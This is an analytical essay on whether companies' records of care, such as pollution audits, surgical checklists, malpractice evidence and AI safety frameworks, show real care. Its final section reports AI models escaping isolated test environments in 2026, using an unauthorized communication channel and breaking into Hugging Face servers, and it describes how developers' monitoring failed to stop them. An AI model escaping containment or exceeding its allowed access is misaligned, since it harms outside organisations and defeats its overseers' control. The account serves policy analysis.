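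Several firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it, so the new auditors apparently were not just more honest people. A court also could not have used an auditor's qualifications and reputation to decide which of its reports to trust.

About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had not filed reports, and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per liter, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30.

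Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit, so a plant at twice the limit risked little by reporting accurately. Measuring only whether plants complied would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

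The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group affect it heavily. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and in a permanent system the engineers might start colluding with the auditors they check.

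The four changes were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. The pollution that auditors reported jumped just as the accuracy bonuses began, which is some evidence that pay mattered. The researchers doubt that higher fees would have achieved much without spot checks, since an auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings.

### The checklist that every hospital said it used

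The false records in Gujarat concerned pollution, but hospitals in Ontario may have kept false records of a precaution, the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The operating team confirms its 19 items aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, antibiotics and a count of the sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before a surgical checklist was introduced with 3,955 patients after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Each hospital had a local project leader, trained its staff, adapted the checklist to its own routines and introduced it in no more than four operating rooms. The study also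 tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% after, so the checklist seems to have changed what they did.

Ontario then made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, starting in July 2010. Across the province, hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from the second half of 2010 onward. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no statistically significant change in deaths or complications. It compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%.

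Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued that Ontario's surgical checklist failed because "it was not actually used". In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, he wrote that if a hospital requires a checklist, whoever is responsible for the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked. In Ontario, a nurse in the same operating room often recorded whether the checklist was used, and would have had to report a surgeon for skipping it.

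Atul Gawande, who helped develop the checklist, made the same objection. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he wrote that British hospitals also reported almost universal use after a mandate, but observers found that teams followed the critical elements in 9% of cases. He also thought that three months was too soon to judge and that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

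In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied that few critics had considered whether the checklist was less effective than they believed. Many of its items were already standard practice in North American hospitals, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. The original trial had no comparison group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could have contributed to its results. The Ontario researchers also found that hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than late adopters.

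Both sides are probably right in part. The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range excludes the near halving of deaths in the original trial, at least for the checklist as Ontario introduced it. It does not exclude the 18% reduction that Gawande cites from a program at 74 US veterans' hospitals, which combined the checklist with a day of team training. Nobody watched enough Ontario operations to establish how often teams used the checklist, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from teams not using it.

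Even an honest record of checklist use can make the checklist look more effective than it is. Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch hospital that candidly recorded full completion for only 39% of operations. Compared with before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower among patients whose teams completed it fully and 57% higher among patients whose teams did not use it. But teams tended to skip it in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die, so the difference is weaker evidence for the checklist than it appears.

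Whether or not the checklist itself works, Ontario's compliance figures were almost useless as evidence because they hardly differed between hospitals. Nearly all of the 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance in the first half of 2013, and the lowest reported 91.6%.

Leape contrasted Ontario with a program to prevent bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he said that before starting, hospitals had to supply a letter of commitment from their chief executive, form a team and spend five months on training and data collection. In nonemergency cases, staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, and they received regular reports of their own infection rates. According to The Incidental Economist, average infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. This comparison also lacked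 a control group, but the hospitals were counting infections, which a nurse could not reduce just by ticking a box.

### What made a record informative

Independent measurement alone does not make a record useful. Under Gujarat's old audit system, qualified outsiders were supposed to measure the pollution that mattered, but they had no incentive to report bad news and no one checked whether they had done the work. The reform introduced both the incentive and the checks. Financial auditors' opinions also seem to have become more reliable after inspectors began checking the auditors' work.

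An audit report is suspect if the plant paid less for it than the measurements cost, such as $480 for measurements that cost $800. A court could check other records the same way by asking for the invoice and the hours worked. A record that almost never contains bad news is also a warning sign. Under the reformed system, auditors reported a third of readings as violations, whereas Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. A high pass rate can be genuine, but then somebody should be able to confirm it by watching a random sample of operations or repeating a random sample of tests.

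An accurate record reduces harm only if someone acts on it. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator was likely to punish them, while plants slightly over the limit mostly kept polluting as before. Michigan's hospitals used their infection counts to correct their own staff. If Ontario's figures had been accurate but nobody had acted on them, patients could have used them to see which hospitals to avoid, but no operation would have been safer.

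OHSAS 18001 is a partial exception, because certified workplaces were safer even though certifiers normally work for the companies they certify. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market where companies did not hire their own auditors. The likely explanation is that OHSAS 18001 was voluntary. A careless workplace gained little from certification and would have had to spend time and money on it, so many probably never applied. Gujarat's plants had to file a report whether they were careful or not, so the reports could distinguish careful plants from careless ones only if the auditors were honest.

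A voluntary certificate could lose this advantage if holding one defeated a negligence claim, because careless companies would then look for a lenient certifier, and certifiers would have a reason to be lenient. Before making a certificate a legal defense, including one from an auditor of AI systems, a legislature should therefore decide who will choose the certifier, who will pay, and who will repeat some of the tests.

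## What the threat of lawsuits does to harm and to records

Companies keep many of their records of care because someone may sue them. That threat can make a company more careful, which would reduce harm. It can also change what it writes down, which may make its records a worse guide to how careful it is. Most of the research on harm comes from medicine, where patients can sue doctors and hospitals for negligence and hospitals have data on injuries and deaths whether or not anyone sues.

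### Damage caps as a natural experiment

Comparing places with many lawsuits to places with few can't show whether lawsuits make care safer, because worse care also leads to more lawsuits. Many US states have capped noneconomic damages in malpractice cases, which allows a better comparison. A patient who wins can recover medical bills and lost wages, plus noneconomic damages for things like pain and suffering. The noneconomic damages are more than half of a typical award (Frakes and Jena, 2015, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*).

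A cap on damages reduces what a careless doctor might have to pay, but it doesn't change how careful the doctor is required to be. Because a patient's lawyer usually takes a share of the award, a cap also makes some cases not worth bringing. If the threat of lawsuits prevents injuries, injuries should rise in states that adopt a cap, compared with states that don't. Suppose they rise from 10 to 12 per 1,000 patients in states with a new cap and from 10 to 10.5 elsewhere. The estimated effect of the cap is the difference between the two increases, or 1.5 per 1,000.

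Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, made this comparison and found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, describes a 2020 draft of the study, which used hospital records from 31 states for 1999 to 2010. Five of those states (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. Afterwards, malpractice payouts per doctor in the five states fell by an estimated 31%, and a combined measure of 22 types of preventable injury rose by 16%. Deaths did not rise, and Black told Relias Media, a trade publisher, that the additional mistakes were not bad enough to kill patients.

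The size of the effect is surprising because lawsuits are a weak threat to a careless doctor. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed an early draft for the online journal Jotwell, points out that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and that one in six valid claims wins nothing, so about 1.7% of negligent injuries lead to a payment. If each injury costs $100,000, the expected payment is about $1,700 per injury. A precaution that costs $20,000 for each injury it prevents would pass Hand's test, but the threat of lawsuits alone would not make it worth buying. Insurers pay most of the bill, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on that doctor's own claims, though doctors do bear the stress, lost time and reputational damage of a lawsuit.

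Even injuries that are unlikely to lead to lawsuits, such as bloodstream infections from catheters, became more common. Zabinski and Black attribute this to a gradual, general relaxation of care. A hospital that expects to pay less for mistakes may spend less on safety everywhere. But anything else that made hospitals in these five states less safe, such as a change in their funding, would also have affected both kinds of injury. The researchers concede they cannot rule this out.

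A cap could also raise the injury rate by changing who is in the hospital. Doctors who fear lawsuits may admit healthy patients to be safe. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients and injures 20 of them, or 2.0%. After a cap, its doctors send home 100 healthy patients who would not have been injured. The hospital now injures 20 of 900 patients, or 2.2%, although its care is no worse. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) raise this problem in their review of the field, *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, though they found no obvious weakness in Zabinski and Black's study except that it looked only at caps.

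### Changing the standard instead of the penalty

A legislature can also change what the law expects of doctors. Frakes and Jena compare changing this standard to lowering a speed limit, and capping damages to reducing the fine for speeding. Courts used to judge doctors by what other doctors in the same area customarily did. Most states switched to a national standard over the second half of the twentieth century, about 16 of them during the period Frakes and Jena studied.

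The switch to a national standard raised the bar in places where local care was worse than the national norm, and lowered it where local care was better. In Frakes and Jena (2014), a draft of the study, quality rose substantially where the standard went up and did not fall where it went down. The measures included deaths in hospital from selected conditions, injuries to mothers during childbirth, avoidable hospital stays and cancer screening. Damage caps had almost no effect on any of them. Even at the end of the confidence interval most favorable to lawsuits, states without a cap would have had only 2% fewer of these hospital deaths.

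The 2016 version, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, concludes more cautiously that quality "may improve" when the law sets a higher standard. Weak regions catching up for other reasons would produce roughly the same pattern, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. If the law requires only what doctors customarily do, most of them already comply, so changing the size of the penalty has little effect on their care. The same would apply to AI if courts let developers define reasonable care by their own customs. The threat of lawsuits might then change the practices of only the few developers who fall short of those customs.

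### Patients who cannot sue

Caps only reduce the threat of a lawsuit, but Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied patients for whom that threat is absent. Members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, though their families can. Anyone in the military health system can sue over negligent care at a civilian hospital. Several military hospitals closed during the study period, which moved many service members to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

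*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of records covering nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less hospital care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence that these patients died or returned to the hospital more often. They caution that military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, and that service members are healthier than most patients.

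This is good evidence that the threat of lawsuits leads to tests that help patients very little, but weaker evidence that the threat prevents no injuries, because military hospitals treat service members alongside family members who can sue, and many precautions protect both. If a hospital trains its nurses to count sponges because a soldier's wife might sue, the soldier benefits too. The study could detect a change in how doctors treat individual patients but would probably miss a change in how the whole hospital operates, which is what Zabinski and Black think they found.

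### Why reviewers read the evidence differently

In the latest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) gathered more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms. They conclude that caps on noneconomic damages reduced the risk of lawsuits, the amount of care and total spending, increased the number of doctors, and did not generally make patients' outcomes worse. One study found that heart patients in states with caps had fewer bypass operations and other such procedures but were no more likely to die of heart disease. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from limits on malpractice awards, paid for the research, which is a reason to check the reasoning closely but not to dismiss the review.

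The conclusion that caps did no harm is too strong by the standard Courtemanche and Garuccio set in their own review. They warn that a finding of no significant effect can mean that a reform did nothing or that the study was too imprecise to tell. If half the studies of a reform find an improvement and half find nothing, they say that it helps in "at least some cases". By the same reasoning, caps harm patients in at least some cases. Most of the studies they list found no significant change in outcomes, but three found that caps made something worse: complications in childbirth, deaths from medical complications, and the nonfatal injuries in Zabinski and Black's study.

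Null results are especially common when the harm is rare. Suppose 1% of patients suffer a preventable injury and a cap raises that to 1.16%. With 10,000 patients in each group, we would expect 100 injuries in one and 116 in the other, and chance would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. With 100,000 patients in each group, the gap would be 160 injuries, and chance would produce it less than once in a thousand studies. In practice the problem is worse because a law affects every hospital in a state at once, so a study of a million patients in five states provides only five tests of the law.

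Counting studies makes this worse. If caps cause injuries, but each of ten studies has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect, on average seven will report no significant effect. The chance that most of the ten detect it is about 5%.

Mello and colleagues' earlier review counted studies in roughly this way because the studies' methods differed too much to combine their results. Most of the 37 studies it covered found no link between the risk of lawsuits and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside childbirth, 15 found none. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) objected that it had grouped changes in the law, some of them minor, with other measures of risk such as insurance premiums. Doing so may have hidden real effects. They also noted that doctors often don't know the law well enough to react when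 it changes.

Mello and colleagues describe several studies in which a reform that limited liability was associated with better outcomes. One such reform, which reduces what each of several defendants must pay, was associated with fewer complications in childbirth. So Needleman goes too far in claiming that all but one of the studies of malpractice reforms had estimates consistent with weaker liability leading to worse care. Rubin and Shepherd estimated that malpractice and other liability reforms between 1981 and 2000 were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, so people buy more of them. But they counted all non-traffic accidental deaths, most of which have nothing to do with how carefully a hospital treats its patients.

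Neither review helps much with the question of legal standards. Mello and colleagues list Frakes and Jena's study as finding no evidence of deterrence, because they report only its results for caps and similar reforms. Courtemanche and Garuccio appear to misread the study. The switch to a national standard demanded better care in weak areas, so a patient there who received poor care had a stronger case. Their review instead describes the switch as raising "the standard required to show malpractice", which sounds like a protection for doctors, and suggests that quality improved because those areas had been short of doctors.

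The medical studies suggest that the size of awards has little or no effect on deaths. It may have a moderate effect on less serious injuries, but the evidence for that depends heavily on one good study. There is also some evidence that a clear demand for better care does more than a larger penalty.

Research on car accidents is no more decisive. Under no-fault insurance, injured people claim from an insurer without proving that anyone was careless, and the law limits their right to sue the other driver. If lawsuits make drivers careful, no-fault laws should lead to more accidents. Engstrom explains in Jotwell that some researchers found a marked increase in road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted pure no-fault systems, but others who used data from US states found no effect. After nearly a dozen studies, the evidence is still mixed. Unlike a company whose AI system injures strangers,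 drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes even when nobody can sue them, because they may be hurt themselves.

### Rewarding the precautions a court can see

Like a training log, the extra tests in Frakes and Gruber's study leave a record. A doctor who orders a scan can show it to a jury years later, but one who spends ten more minutes listening to the patient has little to show. Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, explained the general problem in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987). Under negligence law, a defendant escapes liability by meeting the standard on the things a court can observe. A court may be able to establish how fast a driver was going but not how often she checked her mirrors, so the law gives her a reason to slow down but not to check her mirrors.

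Rewarding visible care can also reduce care that nobody sees. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a paper on how employers should pay people who do several tasks. If an employer can measure only one of the tasks and pays a bonus for it, workers will take time from the others. Teachers who earn a bonus for test scores may spend less time on what the test leaves out.

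The property company with the warehouse agent faces the same choice. Suppose an engineer has ten hours a week for safety. She can spend *v* hours on visible work, such as documenting approvals, and *h* hours on hidden work, such as looking through the agent's activity for odd behavior. Both kinds prevent harm, but each extra hour helps less than the one before, and the hidden work is more useful. The harm prevented each year, in dollars, is

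1,000√v + 2,000√h.

Assume the company is conscientious and cares as much about a dollar of harm to its neighbors as about a dollar of its own. Assume also that its lawyers tell it that each hour a week it spends on visible work will save it $1,000 a year in expected legal costs.

| Visible hours | Hidden hours | Harm prevented | Legal costs saved | Total benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
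| 2 | 8 | $7,070 | $2,000 | $9,070 |
| 5 | 5 | $6,710 | $5,000 | $11,710 |
| 9 | 1 | $5,000 | $9,000 | $14,000 |
| 10 | 0 | $3,160 | $10,000 | $13,160 |

The legal savings lead the company to choose nine visible hours and one hidden hour, instead of two visible and eight hidden. Its file becomes much thicker, but it prevents 29% less harm.

In the example, a company that cared nothing for its neighbors would spend no time on safety without the threat of a lawsuit. With the threat, it would spend all ten hours on visible work and prevent $3,160 of harm, so the example doesn't show that companies would be safer if nobody could sue them. The result also depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same hours. If the engineer had to study the agent's odd behavior to write a convincing record, rewarding the record would increase both kinds of work. A court or regulator can therefore reduce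 the distortion by asking for records that a company can't produce without doing the useful work.

### What lawyers keep out of the file

The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason not to write down bad news. For example, companies that had disclosed weak accounting controls before a restatement later faced more lawsuits than those that had not disclosed theirs. Attorney–client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. So if lawyers hire the investigators after an accident, the company has a better chance of keeping the findings from the people it injured.

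In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods (2023) studied how the threat of lawsuits affects computer security. They interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to data breaches, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. Lawyers often ran the investigation and limited who could see its findings. Some told investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, since this might suggest that the company's earlier security had been inadequate. Increasingly, they asked for no final written report.

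Court decisions had given them reason to worry. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a large breach, in part because the bank would have needed such a report even without a lawsuit. A company may therefore have to disclose a report it writes to improve its security, but it has a better claim to secrecy if it treats the investigation purely as preparation for litigation. The interviews cannot show how many breaches happened because a company lacked a written report. But a security team that never receives one will find it harder to fix the cause of a breach, and insurers will find it harder to learn which precautions work.

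Something similar may have happened in Florida, where voters in November 2004 gave patients access to hospitals' records of harmful incidents, including internal analyses of what had gone wrong. A year later, Barach (2005) wrote in *The Unintended Consequences of Florida Medical Liability Legislation* that hospitals were reporting fewer incidents and that many were telling staff not to document anything a patient could use in a lawsuit. Some meetings where doctors discuss their mistakes had reportedly stopped, and others used fictitious data. Barach, an anesthesiologist who favored changing the law, gave no figures and described some of this evidence as anecdotal. The paper shows how a rule meant to reveal mistakes could lead people to hide them, but not how often that happened.

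Hidden mistakes also complicate the evidence on damage caps. Zabinski and Black counted injuries using hospital billing records. If staff fear lawsuits less after a cap, they may record injuries they would have left out before, and recorded injuries would rise even if care stayed the same. Deaths, which are much harder to leave out, did not rise. There is no direct evidence that staff began recording more injuries, but it is hard to tell from the study whether injuries became more common or were recorded more fully.

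If lawyers advise both careful and careless companies not to write reports after an accident, the absence of bad news in a company's records is weak evidence of care.

### When courts accept the structure as proof

Companies have more reason to build a record for show if judges accept it without asking whether the measures in it work. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, used the term "symbolic structures" for the policies, offices and procedures that make a company look compliant, whether they work well or do nothing. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analyzed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they were effective. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory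 required them to judge something about the employer that they could not observe directly.

Under two Supreme Court decisions from 1998, an employer can often defeat a harassment claim by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedures it offered. If employees avoid these procedures because managers punish those who complain, a low number of complaints may look like proof that the workplace is safe. A judge who asks only whether the procedures exist will still count them in the employer's favor.

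Judges do not always defer to companies in this way. Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard almost never settled a case about technology, and federal judges have rarely reduced a convicted company's fine because of its compliance program. But AI resembles the cases where Edelman and colleagues found the most deference. A judge can easily read the charter of a developer's safety team but can't see whether the team has any influence over the developer's decisions.

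### How hidden records come out

Lawsuits also expose records that companies would prefer to keep private. Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Privilege protects what a company told its lawyers, but not the underlying facts. The warehouse company could refuse to hand over its lawyer's report on the lost vaccines, but its engineer would still have to answer questions about whether the approval step was working. If the company destroyed evidence to keep it from the clinic, the judge could tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company.

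Employees can reveal what discovery misses. In the 1990s a paralegal secretly copied thousands of pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and lawsuits later forced the industry to release millions more. The documents showed that companies had known far more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted. A company that expects its private messages to become public has some reason to behave better as well as to write more carefully.

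How well this works depends on whether the record exists and whether the case gets far enough for a jury to see it. Courts can punish a company for destroying a report, but usually not for deciding never to write one. Most lawsuits also end before a jury sees any documents. Barach reports that only 7% of malpractice cases reached a verdict, and parties that settle often agree to keep what they learned secret.

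AI may make some facts harder to hide, because software can record what an agent does without anyone deciding to write it down. The log would show when the warehouse agent switched off the chiller and whether anyone had approved it. A company could still record little or delete the logs after a week, so its rules for recording and keeping logs are evidence of how willing it is to let others check its work.

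### Insurance and disasters too large to pay for

The medical evidence gives some reason to doubt that ordinary negligence suits will make AI companies much safer. Insurance weakens the threat of a lawsuit if careful and careless customers pay the same premium, as doctors in the same specialty often do. An insurer could test a company's AI agents and charge more when they fail, which would give the company a reason to improve before anyone was hurt. But an insurer that based its prices on a company's written policies and training logs would only give companies another reason to produce those documents.

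Some AI accidents could also cost more than the company responsible is worth. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million a year because it can't lose more than it has. A safeguard that removes the risk for $5 million a year is reasonable under Hand's formula, but a company that considers only its own losses won't buy it. Requiring the company to insure against the full $50 billion would help only if insurers were willing to cover that much and could tell whether the company had the safeguard.

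Courts and researchers also have little to learn from when disasters are rare. Suppose a law halves each company's chance of a serious AI accident from 1% a year to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need data from about 4,700 company-years with the law and another 4,700 without it. With fifty companies in each group, that would take more than ninety years. Malpractice researchers still disagree, even with data on millions of patients. The number of severe AI accidents is therefore a poor measure of whether liability is working, and researchers will have to rely on more frequent events, such as near misses and failed tests.

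### Harm that reasonable care does not prevent

An AI agent may also cause harm when nobody has been careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, an article for the legal news service Law360, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that an agent plans over many steps, so it may cause harm in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. Yao would apply the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings when the agent is only a tool, and would treat cases in which it plans together with its user or drifts off by itself separately.

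Negligence law doesn't make careful surgeons or drivers pay for the harm that remains despite their care, so remaining harm from AI is not in itself a defect of that law. Ramakrishnan defends negligence for AI partly because it is general and flexible. Courts can keep raising the standard of care as better precautions become available. An accident that nobody foresaw may also become foreseeable once it has happened to someone else.

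In negligence cases, courts usually ask how carefully a company acted, and seldom whether it should have been doing the activity at all, or doing less of it. Suppose the property company has taken every worthwhile precaution with its agent, but at each warehouse there is still a 1% chance each year that the agent will cause $80,000 of damage to a neighbor, an expected loss of $800 a year. If the agent saves the company $500 a year per warehouse on electricity, the company and its neighbors would be better off overall without it. A court could in principle treat switching the agent off as a precaution that costs only $500, but it would need to know how much the company gains from the agent. A company that expects to win on its record of care will install the agent in all its warehouses. With 1,000 of them, it would save $500,000 a year while its neighbors lost an average of $800,000.

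Strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, would remove that incentive. The company could no longer win by showing a jury that it had a policy or a complete training log. It would have less reason to produce those records and more reason to spend the engineer's time on whatever prevents the most accidents, visible or not. But the clinic would still have to prove that the agent caused its loss, so the company would still have a reason to keep the agent's logs short.

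## How AI companies' records compare with how their systems behaved

Researchers have compared records of care with separate measures of harm for factories, hospitals and company accounts, but no study appears to have done this yet for AI companies. Such a study would need a count of the harm that each company's systems cause, which companies rarely have to report. The closest evidence is about what developers did after outsiders found faults in their models, and what they had written down before their models broke into other organizations' computers in 2026.

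### What developers did about published faults

Government institutes, universities and specialist organizations test frontier models and publish what they find. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues collected 449 such reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 as adverse, meaning that tests of an identifiable model or developer revealed a possible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for a significant risk.

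For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

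The share of findings that led to a repair could be well above 14%. A developer may fix a fault before release, or in a general update, without crediting anyone, and its lawyers may prefer that. The 86% is therefore not the share of warnings that companies ignored.

Companies so often publish no response to a finding that the lack of one is weak evidence about any single company. Suppose careful developers publicly document a response to 20% of serious findings and careless ones to 5% (both figures are invented). A documented response then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 80%. Finding no response lowers it only from 50% to 46%.

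### Who controls what outsiders see

Developers also influence which faults outsiders can find. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains that developers hold the data, logs and model access that evaluators need. They therefore largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and which results become public. The factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, but at least the auditors' reports had to go to the regulator.

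*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations were done without access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether internal safeguards work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has done two kinds of review on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

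For a second review, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement makes the review more credible, because an evaluator that always agreed with its client would add little.

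But readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, which is better than leaving readers to assume they had seen everything. A court would still have to rely largely on METR's judgment.

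### When models broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own tests and disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real systems. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

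OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so isolating the test environment was especially important. The table compares the two companies, based mainly on their own accounts.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How isolation failed | The models broke out through unknown software flaws | A configuration error left the environment connected to the internet |
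| Where the company already had monitoring | Many training runs and most internal use of coding agents | Internal coding agents and some high-risk tests |
| First known warning inside the company | Late May | The review that began on July 23 |
| Who first noticed a break-in | Hugging Face | Anthropic, when it searched its old tests |
| Time from break-in to discovery by the developer | About nine days for Hugging Face | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents, and seven for a fourth |

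OpenAI had planned for this kind of event. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* defined loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls. In it, the company said it had an incident response plan and listed automated monitoring and employee reports among the ways it might detect an incident.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents communicating through an unauthorized channel and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, security staff repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the unauthorized channel or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

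OpenAI therefore had some working detection behind its plan, but the warnings did not change what people did. An auditor who checked only for a response plan and a monitoring tool would have found both. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI made it after studying the incident.

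Anthropic had a similar gap. In April and August it published accounts of how it monitored its internal coding agents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most of them, the company reviewed only a sample of transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did) after the tests had finished. Both companies could have described their monitoring accurately even if it didn't cover the tests that went wrong.

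One of Anthropic's records was false. The instructions for each test told the model that it had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner whose test environment Anthropic was using. Neither company knew about the open connection until the July review. The people who wrote the instructions probably believed them, but checking the connections carefully before the tests could have revealed the problem.

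### What the safety frameworks required

A published framework could also help a court if it committed the developer to a definite action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development if a model reached a "Critical" level of capability, even if the company did not plan to release it. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the Hugging Face break-in appeared to show that OpenAI's models had reached it.

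Whether they had crossed it is less clear than the critics suggest. The governance framework's top tier for hacking covers a model that can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. The July incident fits the second description fairly well, but OpenAI could dispute how well defended the targets were. The framework was also of limited use for this incident because it covered internal use only "in some cases", and the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

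A dispute earlier in the year involved similar ambiguity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3 Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group was in effect alleging that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI disputed the group's interpretation of the wording. When a commitment is so vague that both sides can cite it, following it is weak evidence of care.

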